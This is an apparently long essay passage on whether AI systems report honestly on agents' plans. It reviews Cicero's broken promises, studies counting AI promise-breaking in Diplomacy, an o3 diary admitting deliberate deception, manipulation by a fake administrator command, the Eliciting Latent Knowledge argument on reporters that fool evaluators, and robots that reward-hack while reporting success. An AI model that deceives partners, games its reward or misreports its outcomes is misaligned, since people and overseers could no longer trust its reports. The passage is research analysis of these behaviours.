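Meta's team described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, says that it generally did not lie about what it was doing because its messages matched its plans. He says this was for strategic reasons. Mike Lewis, another team member, wrote publicly that Cicero's messages corresponded to what it was planning at the time, but that its plans sometimes changed.

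This kind of honesty is narrow, because Cicero makes a new plan after every message and nothing in its design makes it warn a player who is relying on the old one. The filter that protects its interests may even block such a warning.

The conversation also has little influence on Cicero's final choice of move. Cicero picks the action that maximizes

u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

Suppose that, given the conversation, τ assigns a probability of 0.9 to the move Cicero promised and 0.01 to a move that breaks the promise. The second move then has a penalty of 0.003 × log(0.9 / 0.01), or about 0.0135. If value is measured as a share of the final score, Cicero will break the promise for a gain of about 1.4 percentage points. The planner also does not account for how a betrayal might affect Cicero's relationships later in the game.

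Cicero's promises about future turns are even less closely tied to its planning. The planner computes moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitates people fills in the rest of the intent, so Cicero can offer to help next year without having calculated whether helping would be to its advantage.

Peter Park and colleagues went through Cicero's game transcripts for a 2023 survey of AI deception and concluded that Cicero had engaged in premeditated deception. In their main example, Cicero plays France and agrees with Germany that Germany will move into the North Sea. Cicero then promises to support England if anyone enters the North Sea, and afterwards tells Germany that England believes the promise. They argue that this can't be a change of mind, because Cicero made the promise only after planning the attack with Germany.

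Their reading is the natural one, but the transcript doesn't quite prove it. Cicero's plan could have changed between messages and then changed back. The language model could also have written messages that contradicted its intent, and the filter missed about a third of such messages in testing. A promise to help "if anyone attacks" is especially hard to tie to an intent, because an intent lists moves, not conditions. A log of the intent behind each message would show which explanation is right.

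In another transcript, Cicero went offline and then explained its absence with a story about a girlfriend. Intents contain only moves, so they can't prevent this kind of falsehood.

One possible remedy is for agents to punish others for breaking agreements. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* describes agents that do this, which helps to keep the others honest. Cicero's planner doesn't account for future retaliation for breaking a promise, so it has no comparable incentive to keep one.

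### Counting broken commitments

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, avoided the question of what Cicero meant by comparing its words with its orders. If a player commits to an action a in a message and A is the set of orders the player finally submits, then

the commitment is broken if a ∉ A

Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a commitment, so a player who honestly changes their mind is counted as breaking it unless they mention the change. The researchers consider this reasonable because the other player may act on the outdated information.

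The researchers also counted a player as persuaded if they submitted an order that someone had suggested and that was not in their original plan. To measure this, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each negotiation. For Cicero, they used its logged intents.

Two to four people played in each of 24 games, with Cicero in the remaining seats. A program translated messages into a formal representation of the moves they mentioned and compared those moves with the orders players submitted.

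| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, which gives Meta's account some support. The rates of broken commitments are low partly because most messages don't commit the sender to anything. However, only 51% of the messages that the detection program flagged were broken commitments, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance, which involves no specific move.

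However, the players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They knew they were playing against an AI, which may have made them suspicious. They were also poor at detecting lies, spotting five of the 45 that people admitted telling each other. People lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

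Cicero won 20 of the 24 games despite being only about half as persuasive as people were with each other. To find out how much its messages helped it win, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. Three of the seven copies in each game could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent full messages, only the parts about moves, or random messages from old games.

The best of these conditions, the one with only moves, gained the copies 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 centres. So Cicero's strength seems to come mostly from its planner. But copies of the same planner may need little conversation to coordinate, so the experiment doesn't show how much messages help against people.

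Human players who negotiate more tend to gain more territory. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, including apologies, compliments and reasoning. All eight correlated with gains in supply centres that game year, and discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. This doesn't prove that the messages caused the gains, since a player who is doing well may also have more to negotiate about.

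### Detecting a deceptive proposal

Once a message has been turned into moves, a planner can also estimate who would benefit if the message were a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to detect lies. Its detector, CTRL-D, uses the part of Cicero that estimates the value of moves.

Suppose Italy asks France to move an army away from the border and promises to attack Germany in return. CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

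- Bait: how much France would gain by agreeing, if Italy keeps its promise.
- Switch: how much worse off France would be if it agrees and Italy breaks the promise.
- Edge: how much Italy would gain from France's agreement, if Italy follows its own plan instead.

Suppose the value for France is 0.20 if it refuses, 0.26 if it agrees and Italy is honest, and 0.12 if it agrees and Italy is dishonest. The bait is then 0.06 (0.26 − 0.20) and the switch is 0.14 (0.26 − 0.12). A small neural network uses the three quantities and the message's wording to classify the message as deceptive or not.

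The team tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm. Llama 3.1, a small language model from 2024, caught 55% of the lies when the researchers asked it directly, but it flagged almost half of all the messages. Of those it flagged, 9.5% were lies, barely more than the 8% that random flagging would give.

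CTRL-D's main weakness is that it depends on explicit moves. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the software could translate into moves. It was less precise on a larger set of games, including some with Cicero, than in the first test. Human reviewers judged 73% of the messages it flagged in the larger set to be deceptive. The team has not yet tested whether CTRL-D's warnings help people during a game.

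### Language models that play the game themselves

More recent systems let a language model choose the moves. *DipLLM* (2025) trains one for the version of the game without messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) has general-purpose models play the full game with no special training. Its software describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. The same model negotiates and then writes the orders, and it keeps notes between turns in a private diary. The system has no separate planner and no intent that ties the messages to the orders.

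Even models with 24 billion parameters could complete a game, and larger ones generally scored higher. Results also depended heavily on how the prompt described the task. With a more aggressive prompt, one small model playing France won 9 games out of 10 instead of 3. However, the game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders that models submitted in the main benchmark.

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four of the models broke their promises. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another compared them with the next set of orders. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. The models broke 60 to 78% of promises to support another player or join an attack, but only 10 to 30% of promises to stay neutral, which are easier to keep.

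These rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's much lower 0.76%, because they are shares of promises and Cicero's is a share of all messages. They also come from only eight games per model, and repeated runs of the judge agreed only moderately. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, because the models often got support orders wrong. No one ran the same models with and without a shared intent, so we don't know how much one would have helped.

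A model that both reads messages and chooses moves can also be manipulated through those messages. Duffy and colleagues had several models play Turkey and try to win over hostile players, all controlled by Mistral-Small, a small model. Lying succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator command succeeded 31% of the time. Cicero would probably have been harder to manipulate, because a message could change its predictions but its planner still rejected moves that would weaken its position too much. Mistral-Small was the only target in this test, and all the models in the study are now more than a year old.

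The private diaries can provide evidence of intent that Cicero's transcripts lack. According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy*, one OpenAI model, evidently o3, wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". That is much stronger evidence of planned deception than a broken promise alone. But a diary without such an entry wouldn't show that a model was honest, because the model may leave its plans out.

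## How errors pass along the chain and which checks catch them

Nobody can tell from a diary alone that it leaves out a plan. Errors like this are a particular risk when one translation builds on another.

Suppose a translator infers the right goal 90% of the time, encodes goals correctly 90% of the time and writes a correct report 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three translations are right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the agent also succeeds in 90% of its runs, the whole chain works about 66% of the time.

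If the same language model interprets the request and reports the result, its errors in the two steps are unlikely to be independent. Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear the table. The model infers the goal "table empty" and encodes it correctly. The robot achieves this goal by pushing the dishes onto the floor. The model then compares the scene with the goal and reports that the table is clear. The report is true, but it hides the model's misreading of the request because it relies on the same misreading.

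Using a single model for all three translations could make the chain fail less often, because its errors may coincide. If each translation is right 90% of the time, all three are right in 70% of cases when the errors never coincide, about 73% when they are independent, and 90% when they always coincide. But a single model's failures would be harder to notice, because the goal, the outcome and the report would all agree.

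### What a check has to see

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the translator misreads 100 of 1,000 requests and the agent always achieves the goal it receives. A check that compares the report only with the inferred goal always finds a match, so it catches none of the 100 errors. A checker that sees the original request and the raw outcome, such as a photo of the whole room, could notice the dishes on the floor. If it catches 80% of the errors, 20 go undetected, or 2% of all requests.

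The checker will also raise false alarms. If it flags 5% of the 900 correct runs, it raises 45 false alarms on top of the 80 real ones, so more than a third of its alarms are false.

If one checker catches 80 of 100 errors, 20 remain. A second checker that also catches 80% would reduce those to 4 if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, but all 20 would remain if it missed the same errors. Two language models can easily miss the same errors. When two of them judged formal statements in mathematics, one accepted nearly everything the other had accepted.

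### A reporter that learns what people would conclude

A developer could try to train a translator to report honestly by rewarding answers that people judge correct. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how this could go wrong, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor uses a camera feed to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a possible plan. The system then picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

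Some plans might look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The developers therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on people's answers. The argument then has five steps:

1. The predictor's internal state contains the relevant fact. It could hardly predict what a camera will show after tampering without representing the tampering in some way.
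2. People can give reliable answers only about situations they understand.
3. In those situations, two very different reporters give the same answers. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video.
4. Training on people's answers can't distinguish between these two reporters. If people sometimes make mistakes, it favours the human simulator, which copies the mistakes.
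5. The two reporters disagree when a plan fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

So the reporter may answer that the diamond is safe even though the predictor's internal state shows it is gone. The system would then still have a reason to choose plans that fool people.

The argument shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. But they wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any training strategy if they could describe a coherent scenario in which it fails.

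One strategy has a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the result. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws and the observer doesn't think to check for it, a reporter that imitates the observer would get the answer wrong in training. But a reporter could still pass by simulating an unusually thorough observer who checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would fail later, when the system used a trick based on physics that people don't know.

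Another strategy favours simpler reporters, because a reporter that simulates a person needs a whole model of human reasoning. However, that model's complexity is fixed, while direct translation may become more complex as the predictor grows. For example, if the predictor records only what is at each point in space, the direct translator has to infer from that whether the diamond is in the vault.

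Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about favouring faster reporters, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's computations, while a human simulator has to reason from the video each time. They left open whether developers could find training questions hard enough for this advantage to matter.

The translators considered here may be even more prone to human simulation, because a language model starts with extensive knowledge of what people tend to conclude and none of a particular agent's internal vectors. Somniloquy, the system that translates a world model's plans, largely avoided the problem because its training descriptions came from the simulator's true states, a record that isn't available for a robot in a real kitchen.

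### Later work on honest reporters

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into mathematics. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. For an agent that performs optimally under every change to its environment, they proved two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, the agent will always learn to give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.
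- Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the agent may still learn to imitate the evaluator, provided that the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation.

The title makes the second result sound stronger than it is. The result shows only that training can't guarantee an honest agent if the training method has no preference among agents that do equally well. Real training has preferences, such as a tendency to learn simple rules first, and these could favour honesty or work against it. The result also doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal states. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which is a large assumption for a motor controller, whose vectors may contain nothing that corresponds to "dish".

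In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried telling a model how reliable its evaluator was. In one experiment, a small model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. The reward often favoured agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong, and a label in each prompt gave the strength of this bias. After training, the researchers set the label to zero bias, a value the model had never seen. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

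This average combines six training runs that worked well with three that failed. The method also requires developers to know how their evaluator is biased, which was easy here because they had designed the bias. In a second experiment, on political even-handedness, one Claude model wrote the training articles and another graded the results. Harris and colleagues warn that a grader may favour the output of a related model, so here too the grader may share the errors of the model that wrote the articles.

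*Split Personality Training* (2026) used another model to write the training examples and gave it hidden information about which of two system prompts, biased or unbiased, had produced each response. If someone who saw only a model's output could have written all the examples, the easiest thing to learn would be to imitate that outside reviewer.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a translator's situation. It studied methods in which a second language model, the verbalizer, receives a target model's internal states and answers questions about them. On a standard test of these methods, a Llama model that saw only the target's input text scored 64% on average, as did the better of the two methods tested, which used the internal states. The test therefore couldn't show that the verbalizer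 had learned anything from those states.

The researchers then trained a target model on attributes of invented people, such as their favourite food. A verbalizer that had not learned these facts got none of the answers right, although the target knew them. The researchers also taught the verbalizer facts that the target had never learned. A faithful translation should have contained none of these facts, but the two methods still produced them for 12% to 50% of questions, depending on the method and the attribute. Lucky guesses probably account for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. The models were also small, with about 8 billion parameters.

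This failure differs from human simulation because the verbalizer substituted its own knowledge rather than a person's likely conclusion. Similarly, the household robot's translator might report a plan to take dishes to the kitchen because it has learned that dishes normally go there, whatever the robot's internal states contain.

### What each check can detect

Five kinds of check are available to someone who doesn't want to rely on the translator's report alone.

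| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the encoded goal back into words | An encoding that changed the goal, before the agent acts | A misreading that the back-translation repeats, and anything the agent does later |
| Predict the agent's behaviour from the report | Reasons or plans that don't fit how the agent acts | A wrong goal that the report describes accurately, or a false reason that predicts well |
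| Measure the outcome with independent sensors | A bad outcome, whatever the translator reported | Anything the sensors don't cover, tampering, and the agent's reasons |
| Ask a second model | Random slips and misreadings that the models don't share | Errors common to both models, and facts missing from its input |
| Ask the person | A misread goal or an unstated constraint, if the question brings it up | Outcomes that the person can't see or judge |

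Translating the encoded goal back into plain language works badly if the model doing it has seen the original request, because it may report what it expects the goal to be. Even a careful translation could fail in the robot's case. "Remove everything from the table" accurately describes the encoded goal, and a person might approve it without realizing that the robot could push everything onto the floor. It would help to have the model also describe the worst outcome that would satisfy the goal.

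Asking people to predict the outcome could catch the mistake if the question is specific enough. From "The robot will clear the table", most people would predict that the dishes will end up in the sink or dishwasher, but running the plan in a simulator would show them on the floor. If people were asked only whether the table would be empty, their prediction would be correct and wouldn't reveal the mistake.

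A camera that covers the floor would catch the problem after the dishes had fallen. Christiano and colleagues think adding independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to depend on it. A sufficiently capable planner might find ways to fool every sensor, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. This is less worrying if training gave the agent no reason to influence the sensor. Developers should therefore keep at least one sensor out of the reward, so that an agent that learns to heat the thermometer doesn't also fool the check.

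A second model is much more useful if it receives the original request and the raw outcome. If it receives only the first model's summary, it can't learn about the dishes. Using a model from another developer may reduce shared errors but won't remove them all, because models from different developers learn from much of the same text.

Asking the person is the only way to check directly what they wanted. If the translator asked, "Should I put the dishes in the sink?", the answer would show whether the sink was the right place before anything broke. But the translator has to realize that the destination matters, and agents in the studies of underspecified prompts rarely asked about missing constraints. The person also can't reliably judge what they can't observe, such as whether a robot's policy really took the glasses into account.

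Combining these checks helps most when they rely on different evidence. Two models reading the same report could easily miss the same error, but a question asked before the run and a floor camera used afterwards would be unlikely to fail together.

### What models' explanations of themselves can tell us

Researchers have used the prediction check extensively on language models that explain their own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a model to decide, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain its answer. Another model then predicted the first model's answer for a patient who differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

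gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained real information about how the models decide. However, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle against active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

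The most relevant result for a translator comes from Mayne and colleagues, who replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Outside explainers thus provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit without access to the model's internal states.

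This result is encouraging because a translator is always an outside explainer, but it applies only partly to trained agents. The explainers were language models describing other language models, and most of the questions were about familiar subjects such as health and income. Models trained on similar text probably weigh a patient's age and cholesterol in similar ways, so one can often guess what influenced another's answer. A motor controller has learned from forces and joint angles, and the factors behind its actions may be nothing like those a language model would guess. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when it assumed that agents on a simulated rescue mission were trying to rescue people.

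*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to describe its own internal processes generally worked better than training a different model to describe them, even when the other model was much more capable. This small advantage depends on a model's access to itself, so it doesn't transfer to a language model explaining a separate agent.

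Other evidence suggests that even this self-knowledge is limited. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to detect their own internal states. In some of these, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model, so success didn't require access to internal states. In another, models had to report whether someone had altered their internal states directly. Four open-weight models often reported an alteration when the researchers had only written an unusual prompt. The models may have detected that something was odd without being able to tell what it was.

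Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at each step. One of their tools did nothing but was described as restoring a neutral state. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none was closer to finishing. A tool with a neutral description had a much smaller effect. Szeider notes that the ratings could be faithful to some internal state that the wording changed. But they were a poor guide to progress on the task, which is what a person reading a report usually wants to know.

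These findings concern reports about internal states, whereas those of Mayne and colleagues concern reasons for a choice, so the two don't contradict each other. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since each test makes different assumptions and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

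One training method could transfer to a translator more easily. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inserting a word or phrase into a question changed the model's answer. The model was rewarded for mentioning the insertion when it changed the answer and for leaving it out when it didn't. Before training, an insertion's influence on the answer had almost no correlation with whether the model mentioned it. Training raised the correlation to as much as 0.66 on the kinds of questions used in training and 0.69 on other datasets. But the improvement transferred little between random insertions and phrases that stated a user's opinion.

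The reward depends only on behaviour, so developers could compute it for any agent whose inputs they can change. For the heater, they would change the electricity price, see that the power stays the same, and penalize the translator for citing price as a reason. The weak transfer suggests they would have to vary many inputs, not only the price.

### Whose character the user meets

A person who asks a robot to clear the table talks only to the language model that translates the request. If the language model writes "I'll be careful with the glasses", the person may conclude that the robot is careful, although the robot's policy may not distinguish glass from plastic. The robot lacks the courtesy and caution in that message, which come from the language model's training.

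The translator's caution protects people only while requests go through the translator. In the robot system built by Lima and colleagues, the language model refused an order to fly to Paris. The robot's skills had no way to judge which orders to accept, so a program that called them directly would bypass the language model's caution.

A translator can reduce the confusion by stating which system did what. For example, it can say "The controller cut the power at noon, and I estimate that the room will reach 20 degrees by two", which separates the controller's action from the translator's own prediction. Saying "I turned the heating down because I thought you'd be warm enough" would merge the two and add an invented, considerate motive.

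Several studies suggest that people can trust fluent explanations more than they should. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite two studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. They warn that this can make errors harder for users to detect. The students in the rescue-mission study also had difficulty detecting errors.

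The persuasion studies concern models that explain their own answers, so they are only indirect evidence about a translator that speaks for another system. Work on rewriting technical explanations is closer to the translator's task. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, language models can distort such explanations when turning them into readable stories, by leaving things out, reading too much into them or inventing causes. The researchers recommend a fixed output format and a separate verification step.

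None of this isolates the effect of tone. A direct test would show two groups the same agent and log, give one group a warm report and the other a plain one, and compare how often each group accepts a bad action.

### Goals written in language

One way to avoid misleading reports might be to store the agent's goals as text that anyone can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that this makes agents much easier to understand. Their language agents call a language model repeatedly and keep files of sentences that serve as beliefs, desires, plans and observations. A person can read these files to find out what the agent is pursuing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast these agents with Gato, a single network trained on text, images and games, whose reasons for an action can be hard to state.

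An earlier version of the paper, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted online, described language agents as having desires and beliefs. The later version says the agents "function as though they have" them, and the argument doesn't depend on whether these mental states are real.

The claim is most convincing when the text drives the behaviour. In one example, a character in a simulated town has the goal of running in a local election. The program gives the language model the character's stored goals and memories, the model writes a plan for the day, and the character follows the plan. If someone changed the goal to opening a bakery, the plan should change too. We can therefore test whether text drives an agent's behaviour by editing the text and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

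The heater controller would fail this test. A developer could save an easy-to-read file next to it containing "Goal: keep the room at 22 degrees", but the file would be wrong because the controller's formula would still use a target of 20.

Even in a language agent, the text may not reveal everything that influences a plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss experiments in which a hint in the prompt swayed a model's answer, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. They are not very worried, because they think language agents would not receive biased prompts and they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. Neither reason is reassuring now, since real users often include their own opinions in a request, and Mayne and colleagues found highly misleading explanations in newer models without planting any hints.

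Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the language model has no reason to mislead, partly because nobody tells it that its output controls an agent. That premise no longer holds in general, since developers now train and prompt models to act as agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest having a second model grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and blocking any plan that fails. This would catch a dangerous plan only if the danger appeared in the text, so a plan such as "Remove all objects from the table" would probably pass.

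When a translator works with a separate trained agent, the written goal controls how the translator encodes the task but not the agent's policy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that was supposed to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so it learned to flip the brick over. They argue that a language agent would avoid this because someone could tell it to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones. But if a separate trained policy does the stacking, the translator still has to turn that instruction into a target state, a reward or a choice of skill, and the same mistake can occur at that step.

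They expect language agents to struggle with tasks that require practical skill, and suggest adding modules trained by reinforcement learning for narrow tasks. The agent's files would then show what it had asked a module to do, but not what the module had learned to pursue.
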